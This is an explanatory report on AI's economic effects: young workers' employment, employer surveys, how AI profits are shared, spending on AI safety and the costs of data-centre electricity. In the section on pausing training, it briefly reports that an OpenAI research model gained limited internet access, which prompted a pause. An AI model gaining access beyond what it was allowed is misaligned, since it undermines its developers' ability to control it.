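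The labour share falls whenever total pay grows more slowly than output. A company that produces $1 million of value and pays its staff $600,000 has a labour share of 60 per cent. If AI raises the value to $1.2 million and total pay to $660,000, workers earn 10 per cent more in total, but their share falls to 55 per cent. Automation lowers the share because the income from an automated task goes to the machine's owner, while new tasks for people raise it. A tool that makes everybody better at the same work can leave it unchanged.

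Economists state the condition more exactly using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace people with machines when machines get cheaper. If the cost of machines falls by 1 per cent relative to wages and companies respond by using more than 1 per cent more machinery per worker, spending on machines rises relative to spending on pay. The labour share then falls, whereas it rises if the increase in machinery per worker is less than 1 per cent. A company with market power can also raise its prices above its costs, which adds to profits without adding to pay.

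Workers are customers too, so cheaper goods can raise what their wages buy even if their pay stays flat. Most people have gained this way from the process Nordhaus described. But cheaper software does not make up for a lost salary, and governments lose payroll tax when people lose their jobs.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a time. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or perform. Software development and customer service rank high.

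Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other occupations it grew about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers in the exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose 6 per cent.

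The shortfall comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people; dismissals have not risen much. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, which the researchers identified from records of users' requests to Claude. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment has held steady or grown. AI has barely affected base pay, so the people losing out so far are those who did not get a job.

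Pay can adjust faster for workers without a salary. Marciniak cites a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou of freelancers whose work overlaps heavily with what text and image generators produce. Their employment and earnings fell after the tools came out, and a strong record did not protect them.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim that AI caused the gap they measured. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge in some respects before ChatGPT. Hamel and Zanini (2026) emphasize this earlier divergence in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, citing a study led by Morgan Frank that found entry-level conditions in exposed jobs began to weaken in early 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic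 position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. They also found the gap when they excluded technology firms, and when they accounted for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

Studies using other data have reached different results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts two of them. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in more exposed sectors up to 2024, while Tucker found less early-career hiring in exposed industries just after ChatGPT's release, though part of that trend may be older. RAND's essays cover 2005 to 2023 and find faster job growth in exposed occupations with little change in average wages. Most of that period came before chatbots, so these findings are weak evidence about chatbots' effects. The studies also measure different groups, and a sector can add jobs overall while hiring fewer early-career workers.

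### What employers report

Studies of individual companies are more encouraging. Semafor reports that Ramp, a business-payments company, found that firms using AI expanded their workforce by 10.2 per cent in the two years after adopting it, and that entry-level jobs grew even faster. Marciniak cites similar work by Babina and colleagues, in which American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales and employment, with the gains concentrated among larger firms. But companies that expect to grow are also more likely to buy new tools, so the growth in both studies may have little to do with AI. Firms that expand may also be taking customers and jobs from firms that do not.

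In two surveys, more employers reported or expected hiring than cuts. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives. Among those whose companies had at least explored AI, 46 per cent said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent said they reduced it. Higher Ed Dive's *More employers say AI is driving, not reducing, job growth* covers a ZipRecruiter survey in which 30 per cent of employers expect AI to be the main reason for a larger headcount in 2027, while 21 per cent expect it to shrink their staff. A year earlier, more had expected cuts than growth.

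These answers and the payroll figures can both be true. The surveys count employers, so a small firm that hires two people counts as much as a large one that hires two thousand fewer. Entry-level hiring can also grow in jobs that AI hardly affects, as it did in the payroll data. Employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expect AI to create about 19 million jobs worldwide and displace about 18 million by 2032, according to IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026). The net gain of about a million would do little for many of the 18 million. Cashiers face the largest losses from all causes, and the survey includes no similar occupation that employers expect to grow.

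### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that helps workers prepare for AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. It has 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to hires that companies never made, which fits the payroll study.

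The size of the gap depends on the trend line used for comparison. There would be no gap if that line showed white-collar employment growing about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before. Growth does slow for ordinary reasons, such as an ageing workforce.

The researchers name two rival explanations. Higher interest rates make expansion more expensive, and American rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as office hiring weakened. Companies had also hired very heavily during the pandemic and later stopped replacing people who left. The timing of the early losses favours both explanations, because Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the decline in finance, information and professional services to late 2022, when hardly any company was using a chatbot.

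Higher interest rates and the end of the hiring spree explain the later job losses less well than the early ones. Undoing a hiring spree should return employment to its trend, so it does not explain why employment fell 1.5 million below it. The gap among young workers in exposed jobs also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly moved in the wider economy. AI therefore probably accounts for some of the missing jobs, and for more of the recent ones than the early ones, but nobody has shown how many.

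RAISE US has funding from Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). The funders have mixed interests, since an AI company may want to play down job losses but also to advertise how much work its product can do.

Output in these office sectors has kept growing while employment has fallen. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, concluded in March 2026 that revised national figures had begun to show productivity gains from AI. If output per worker keeps rising and pay does not rise with it, labour's share of income will fall, as Krugman predicts. Flat base pay in the ADP data is an early hint of this, but the data cover only one set of firms over three and a half years.

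### How investors, executives and the public would share the profits

Companies have some choice over how to use the money AI saves them. Just Capital, a non-profit that polls Americans about how companies should behave, first asked about this in autumn 2025. Investors wanted most of the gains to go to shareholders, while the public preferred to spread them across lower prices, support for workers and spending on safety. In Semafor's *Investors vs. the public* (2025), Just Capital's chief executive was encouraged by how many shareholders were willing to share any of the gains with employees and customers.

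The group asked again in April 2026, questioning 1,000 adults, 102 institutional investors and 105 executives and board members. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) gives the proportion of each group that put a use of AI profits among its top three:

- Reinvesting in the workforce was a priority for 63 per cent of the public and 67 per cent of investors.
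- Lower prices were a priority for 57 per cent of the public, 46 per cent of investors and 40 per cent of executives.
- Research and development was a priority for 72 per cent of executives and 48 per cent of investors.
- Returns to shareholders were a priority for 54 per cent of executives and 46 per cent of investors.

The survey included only about 100 investors and 100 executives, so each of their figures could be off by around ten points, and the difference between investors and the public on the workforce may be due to chance. The gap between executives and everyone else on helping displaced workers is too wide to be chance. Fifty-eight per cent of the public and 43 per cent of investors thought companies should spend more than 5 per cent of their AI investment on this help, compared with 17 per cent of executives. Only 13 per cent of executives said their company takes part in an industry-wide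 fund for displaced workers, and 27 per cent said it gives advance notice of layoffs.

Changes between the surveys are harder to interpret. Just Capital (2026) warns that the second survey left out people who neither use AI nor care about it, about 28 per cent of the original sample, so its public sample was more favourable to AI. The public's view of who benefits was stable from the second survey to the third, with 72 per cent saying that AI benefits shareholders and 32 per cent that it benefits workers. In a separate poll, Just Capital found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 62 per cent of Republicans, want everyone to receive a direct financial benefit from AI companies' wealth. Almost every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits.

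### Broad gains and narrow ones

Cheap or free access to AI is the gain that has spread furthest. More than half of American adults under 65 use these tools, and people with modest incomes value them nearly as much as the rich do. But the typical user's benefit is small, about $140 a year. The large benefits go to a minority who use AI constantly, many of them for work.

AI companies' staff and the trades that build data centres have received higher pay, but the payroll data show no general rise in base pay from AI. Businesses that use AI may be gaining a good deal, but how much they pass on in lower prices or higher wages is still unknown.

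The losses fall on fewer people than the benefits to users do, but they are much larger per person. A 23-year-old who spends a year out of work because a company did not hire beginners might lose $40,000 in pay, nearly 300 times what the typical user gains from a chatbot in that year. That person may well use AI heavily, but even a surplus of $500 a month would offset only $6,000 of the loss.

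## How much is spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk, and how much would be worth spending?

Anyone who pays to make an AI catastrophe less likely also protects people who paid nothing, so each possible funder has a reason to let others pay. Governments, foundations and AI developers all spend some money on reducing the risk, and a developer that delays training a model also gives up time.

### Who pays now

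The easiest part of the total to find is the budgets of the three government bodies that test frontier models or regulate their developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American body's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's. Dollar figures for Britain and the EU are approximate.

| Payer | Latest figure | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
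| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million a year | About $15 million this year with a loan |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year ($81 million) | Another £120 million promised in October 2026, over an unstated period |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million ($55 million) | An older figure that covers much more than safety |
| Philanthropic funders | About $40 million in one round of grants in 2025 | One foundation only |
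| Developers' safety staff and computing | No separate figure in Anthropic's account of its computing | Economists have to assume a percentage |
| Developers' delays | Anthropic at least six weeks; OpenAI eleven days, plus two weeks for some training | Shareholders and waiting customers bear the cost |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Six companies to have safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December | A voluntary promise |

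The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre's regular budget has not changed in three years. The centre gets less than a fifth of the $55 million that Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for AI research, a sum cited in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a $10 million loan spread over two years brings the centre's total this year to about $15 million.

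Larger sums are under discussion. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a request for $28 million for the next fiscal year. A House bill would allow $20 million, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, expects the centre to eventually need closer to $100 million a year. The centre has problems besides funding. It has no permanent director, the administration stopped it from publishing its test results in June, and no developer or agency has a legal duty to act on its findings.

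The science ministry's research plans (DSIT 2025) budget £60 million a year until 2030 for Britain's AI Security Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute. If the institute spends this over the next three financial years, its budget will rise to about £100 million a year. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the tech industry's trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security in the whole package, but most of that is for biological and cyber defence rather than testing models. As part of the package, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value.

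The larger British budget seems to produce results. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found.

The EU's AI Office has fewer people on frontier safety but more power over developers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to their models and fine them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports over 40 people in its safety unit, while Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 in the unit that evaluates frontier models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. Before these hires, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's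 budget at €46.5 million. If that budget were divided in proportion to staff, the safety unit would get about €13 million.

Together the three bodies receive about $150 million a year, even if the whole EU figure counts as safety spending. Anthropic's computing cost a little over $100 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so their combined annual budgets would have covered about a day and a half of it.

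Among foundations, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the best-known funder of AI safety research. In February 2025 it planned to give about $40 million to technical work over five months. It is also Transformer's main funder, a possible conflict of interest when Transformer argues for bigger safety budgets. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion, to be split between curing diseases and what it calls AI resilience. If Anthropic's founders spent 1 per cent of their pledged shares on safety each year, they would provide about $1.1 billion a year at the offer price, seven times what the three public bodies get, but they have not promised to do so.

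Developers probably spend more on safety than governments do, but it is hard to say how much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which models how a developer should divide its computing, assumes 5 per cent for safety research, 50 per cent for research that makes models more capable and 45 per cent for customers. If Anthropic's computing bill divided like that, safety computing would cost it about $2 billion a year. Anthropic's filing does not confirm the percentage. In it, the company describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. It does not list safety separately, so it could move chips from safety to customers without outsiders noticing.

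In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing it had then secured on working out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing. A published percentage would also need a definition of safety spending. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer can count the work as either safety or product development.

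### Paying by waiting

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its makers intend) and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has also held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

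Six weeks of computing at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would cost about $4.5 billion. Delaying its next model by six weeks would cost the company much less, because the chips could do other work in the meantime. The company's loss would come from receiving the model's revenue later. Shareholders would bear that loss, and customers would wait longer for a better product.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research, and its rivals have no duty to stop. Whether the delay was worthwhile therefore depends on how much Anthropic improves its security before January.

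OpenAI paused training in response to problems, so its pauses were closer to repair than to prevention. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also paused some training for two weeks in August. Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access, a lasting burden that isn't included in any count of days lost.

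### Safety teams and auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments named after the Trump administration's term for all AI. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and in early November ABC News reported that his administration had not said how it would check on them. Deadlines followed a month later. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

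The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards exist. A company that hires its own auditor can replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. According to Transformer, a draft bill in Congress would go a little further by requiring frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, but it would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The companies initially pay for these teams and auditors, but customers may end up bearing some of the cost because the main American rivals have all made the same promise. The commitment probably changes little in the short run for several signatories, because they had safety staff before the accord.

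### What a 1 per cent risk is worth avoiding

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much prevention would be worth. He considers only the worst outcome, in which AI kills everyone, and his main calculation counts only the deaths of people alive now.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price anyone would accept for certain death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

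Jones applies the same figure to AI. One per cent of $10 million is $100,000, so the average American should be willing to pay that much to avoid a 1 per cent chance of being killed. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but the payment protects all the years a person has left and can be spread over the time before the danger arrives. Over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5 per cent of GDP. If the danger came within one decade, it would be over 10 per cent.

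Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in reduced economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people at risk. He grants that 4 per cent may not have been the right amount. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that lost economic activity, which was most of the cost of Covid, counts as spending. The activity lost by postponing a training run counts in the same way.

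The $100,000 is what removing the whole risk would be worth to each person. If spending that much per person removed only a tenth of the risk, people would be paying ten times what the protection was worth to them. Jones built his fuller model to account for spending that removes only part of the risk.

### Jones's fuller model

In the model a single typical person divides income between consumption and prevention during a period of about ten years. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or never does. The best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar of prevention does as much good as a dollar of consumption. Jones reduces this to one line:

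s / (1 − s) = E × R × V

Here s is the share of income spent on prevention and R is the risk. E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 180, because $10 million is roughly 180 times the $56,000 an average American consumes in a year. With E at 0.01 and R at 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

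For a more exact answer, Jones has to assume how spending affects the risk. He starts with a risk of 1 per cent, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP halves the removable part, and each further year's GDP halves what is left of it. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years.

The share worth spending changes a good deal when a single assumption changes. It falls to 8.3 per cent if either the starting risk is 0.5 per cent or a life is valued at $5 million. If the danger is twenty years off, it is 10.2 per cent a year, because the spending is spread over more years. Counting future people has the largest effect, raising the share to 29.5 per cent when Jones adds a future population the size of today's and values each of those lives twice as highly, because a newborn has more years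 ahead than a 40-year-old.

Nobody knows the right assumptions, so he also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. The risk varied between 0 and 2 per cent, the share of it that could be removed between 0 and 100 per cent, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million.

| | Main version | Some weight on future people | Risk of up to 10 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
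| Average best spending, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which at least 1 per cent of GDP is best | 65% | 84% | 87% |
| Runs in which zero is best | 33% | 15% | 13% |

This is the source of the often-quoted result that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most cases. The zeros come from runs in which the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. In the January 2025 version, Jones called such spending "optimal" in most scenarios, while in the March version he wrote only that it "can be justified". But he told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

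In each random run, the person knows the risk and how much spending would reduce it before deciding what to spend. A government has to set one budget without knowing either, so the average amount chosen across the 10 million runs is not necessarily the best budget for a government.

### A mismatch in the arithmetic

The main result of Jones's model does not fit the assumptions behind it. In his August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, less than a third of the cost of about $85,000 a person. Yet the best level of spending in the same model is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

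The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a fraction of income over the ten-year period but measures the value of life in years of consumption. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods of it, so using 180 makes prevention look ten times as cost-effective as it is. With both in the same units, the best level of spending under the main assumptions is zero, while the one-line formula gives 0.18 per cent of GDP instead of 1.8 per cent, though 0.18 per cent is still about $55 billion a year.

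Correcting the units makes the best level of spending depend much more on the size of the risk. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending on prevention is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, the best level is about 8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. With the corrected units, giving future people the weight they have in Jones's 29.5 per cent case raises the best level at a 1 per cent risk from zero to about 5 per cent of GDP a year.

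A simpler test needs no assumption about how the risk falls as spending rises. Lowering the chance of everyone's death by 0.01 percentage points, say from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion to all 340 million. An extra $1 billion of prevention is therefore worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 3 in 10 million. Multiplying the US centre's budget by a thousand would cost $10 billion a year, and each year's spending would have to lower the risk by about 3 in a million. Because that requirement is modest, the test supports spending far more than governments do now, but it does not support any particular percentage of GDP.

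The test also leaves out people in other countries and all future generations, and counting them would only increase the value of prevention. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which gives no special weight to the distant future. They think democratic governments should prefer that argument, because one based on future generations could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

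### When the probability is uncertain

Every figure in these calculations depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Disagreement about that probability is a weaker reason for spending nothing than it may seem, because the calculations use the average risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent, the average is 2.55 per cent. High estimates therefore influence the answer much more than low ones. That is reasonable if the people who give high estimates are as well informed as the others. If they are mostly people who worry more, or who work on AI safety because they worry, the average will be too high.

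The $10 million figure may also not apply to larger risks. Economists estimate it from choices about small ones, such as how much extra pay people want for a job with a slightly higher death rate. People may not be willing to pay a hundred times as much to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death as to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk, partly because they cannot pay more than they have.

Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people feel that the first is far worse because nobody would be left to recover, and on that view the calculation undervalues prevention.

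### How much risk growth could justify

A society could respond to a dangerous technology by spending on prevention, refusing the technology, or accepting the danger in return for the benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year.

Suppose that each year of using such an AI carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about six years' consumption to an average American, so this risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. The gain from growth is 10 per cent, so society should go ahead. The value of a year of life rises as people get richer. Once it reaches ten years' consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and society should stop. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the loss is 12 per cent from the start and society should never begin.

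How long society should keep running the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists call risk aversion. Under a common assumption called logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. The best choice is then to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, as many economists assume, the best choice is to run it for only about four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. With still more risk aversion, the best choice carries about a 2 per cent chance of extinction.

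In the more cautious cases, wellbeing has a ceiling, and rich people are already close to it. Society should then accept no more than a 7 per cent risk, or 2.6 per cent with the higher risk aversion, even in return for unlimited consumption overnight.

If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average, the acceptable risk in the cautious cases would rise to between 25 and 30 per cent. A person who would otherwise die of cancer or old age may reasonably accept some chance of dying from AI instead. So people who expect AI to cure most diseases and people who fear it can both use Jones's method and reach opposite conclusions about policy.

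These limits assume that society must either take the AI now, with its risk, or never have it. A commentary on *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* adds two other options, a pause for safety work and growth from less advanced AI. The case for accepting a high risk is weaker if the economy can grow without advanced AI. If a few years' delay could halve the danger, a society willing to accept a 25 per cent risk should still prefer to wait and face 12.5 per cent. Spending on safety during the delay is then an alternative to accepting the present risk.

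### Whether money can buy safety

Jones assumes, for illustration, that spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk by a quarter. Gan reaches much more hopeful numbers, with a larger effect from a much smaller sacrifice. In Gan's scenario, customers give up about 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received while AI advances from automating programmers to outperforming top human experts. Moving the computing behind those services into safety research, most of it early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is smaller to begin with. Both effects are assumed, not measured. Until there is evidence, the main disagreement about budgets will be over how much safety research reduces the risk.

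Gan also asks whether the computing should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers means they lose services at once. Taking it from capability research delays better models, but the delay gives safety research more time. Which choice is cheaper depends on whether chips that finish research work can then serve customers. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates from those accounts that cutting capability research is cheaper than taking the computing from customers.

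Some of the money would be wasted because qualified people are scarce. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that the government struggles to hire testers who could easily earn more at a company, FedScoop reports. Training new people takes years, and if the number of qualified people stays about the same, a larger budget raises the pay of a few hundred specialists more than it increases the work they do. A country therefore could not sensibly go from $10 million to $310 billion in one budget, even if Jones's higher figures were right. It could spend the first additional billions on things that already exist, such as computing for outside researchers, security at the developers and more staff for the British institute.

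A government can also lower the risk without much research, by slowing AI development. Jones lists slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as medical research tools, as possible strategies. The benefits of AI then arrive later, as they did with Anthropic's delay, and this loss does not appear in any budget.

### One citizen standing in for everyone

Both of Jones's models contain a single typical person who receives all of AI's benefits, bears all of its risk and pays for all efforts to reduce it. This is a normal simplification for estimating how much a whole country should spend, but it leaves out any difference between the people who benefit and the people who bear the risk or pay to reduce it.

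A typical user gains about $140 a year from chatbots and may own almost no shares. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over two decades, avoiding it is worth about $5,000 a year to that person, far more than the chatbot. A founder with a $20 billion stake faces the same risk, but even if he values his own life at $1 billion, avoiding it is worth $10 million to him, a two-thousandth of the stake. The $140 leaves out what the typical user may gain in future from cheaper goods and better medicine, and the founder may care a great deal about other people. But if each considered only personal gains and losses, they would choose very different amounts of safety, and the founder has more say over how much there is.

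In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones argues that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble for higher living standards, because extra income is worth more to them and they have less to lose. But a poor household has no reason to accept the risk if it would receive little of the growth. Jones's reasoning also implies that very rich people should be the most cautious, which does not match how AI founders behave. He suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may not be very averse to risk. Competition is another possible explanation, since each developer may believe that the danger will come whether or not it stops.

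A model with a single citizen also can't show who would pay for prevention. At 1 per cent of GDP, $310 billion a year comes to about $900 for every American if everyone pays the same, which is trivial for a founder but a month's food for a poor family. Developers could not pay this out of current revenue. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year, a third of the amount needed. They could more easily pay for a $10 billion programme, which would take about 9 per cent of their revenue, through a fee like those that fund regulators in other industries. Taxpayers would have to pay most of the cost of a programme on the scale of Jones's larger figures.

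## Which everyday costs of AI already fall on the public?

People pay some of the costs of AI whether or not a catastrophe happens. Researchers have studied electricity costs most closely, but they still disagree about whether data centres raised household bills before 2025. States have published some figures on tax breaks. Estimates of the costs of cyberattacks and lost payroll tax are mostly guesswork.

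### How a data centre changes other people's bills

A utility has large fixed costs for power lines, substations and often power plants, and it recovers them through the price of each kilowatt-hour. Suppose those costs are $1 billion a year and the utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the price of each includes 10 cents for fixed costs. Then a data centre opens and buys another 2 billion. If the utility has enough spare equipment, it spreads the same $1 billion over 12 billion kilowatt-hours and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If it has to spend another $300 million a year on lines and plants, the charge rises to 10.8 cents for everyone.

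In the worst case, a utility builds for a data centre that never opens, and its existing customers then pay 13 cents. Asa Watten, an economist at the research institute EPRI, warned in Fortune (2026) about fixed costs when "your denominator is less than you thought it would be".

Large electricity customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households. Utilities compete to attract technology companies, and *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) describes how a utility can fund discounts for them by spreading the cost over its other customers.

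Many utilities also buy power in wholesale markets, where extra demand raises the price for every buyer. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 data centres that companies have announced in Texas. Together they would add 1.64 cents to each kilowatt-hour a household buys, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices would cause about two thirds of the increase, and new transmission lines would cause the rest. The increase would fall to 0.92 cents if developers could build gas plants near the data centres. The estimate assumes that all the projects go ahead by 2030, which is unlikely.

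### The 2025 increase in Ohio

In June 2025 the average monthly bill at AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, rose by about $27. AEP Ohio buys power and passes on the price, which rose by 36 per cent for customers on its default plan. Five other Ohio utilities had increases of 10 to 30 per cent (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2025). OAIMA's *AEP Ohio Says Cost of Electricity Will Increase Starting in June* (2025) quotes an AEP Ohio vice-president who blamed demand outrunning supply, "especially from data center customers".

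Much of the increase came from auctions held by PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC. Through them, PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. All the plants it selects in an area normally get the same price, so when PJM expects more demand it pays more for old plants as well as new ones. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent watchdog, attributes $29.4 billion of these payments to data centres, or 46 per cent of the total from the last four auctions.

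NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) describes the $29.4 billion as the cost to customers over roughly the past two years. But the auctions cover supply until the middle of 2029, so customers have yet to pay much of it. Some of the money is a transfer, like the higher rents in San Francisco, because it goes to the owners of plants that were already running. Customers still pay the full amount, but the country has not used up that much labour and materials.

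In the first half of 2026, these charges added about $11 to the $114.50 wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour, or 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The watchdog's calculation leaves out any effect of data centres on transmission costs or the price of the energy itself (Utility Dive, 2026).

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, commissioned the consultancy E3 to review the evidence. According to the coalition's *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026), E3 attributed about half of the recent rise in PJM's capacity prices to data centres. If that share also applies to AEP Ohio's increase, data centres cost its average household about $13 a month, or $160 a year. That is close to the $168 to $216 a year that NPR reports for Maryland, and slightly more than the $140 a year that the typical chatbot user gains. In a household with one such user,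 the added cost would cancel the benefit.

### Why studies of household prices disagree

The best evidence that data centres lower bills comes from the years before 2025. Companies may build data centres in states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so simply comparing states can be misleading. To avoid this problem, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated the effect using the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. They assume that, after adjusting for population and economic output, the plan affected electricity prices only by influencing where companies built data centres. On that basis, they estimate that data centres lowered the average household's rates by about 6 per cent between 2019 and 2024.

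That assumption is open to doubt because highways also attracted factories and suburbs, and the statistical link between the highways and the data centres is fairly weak. Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, which utilities largely fund.

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2010 to 2024, found that household electricity rates rose by 2.1 per cent after data centres arrived. Average rates at investor-owned utilities rose by 5.6 per cent. Rates rose less where the new demand made fuller use of existing equipment.

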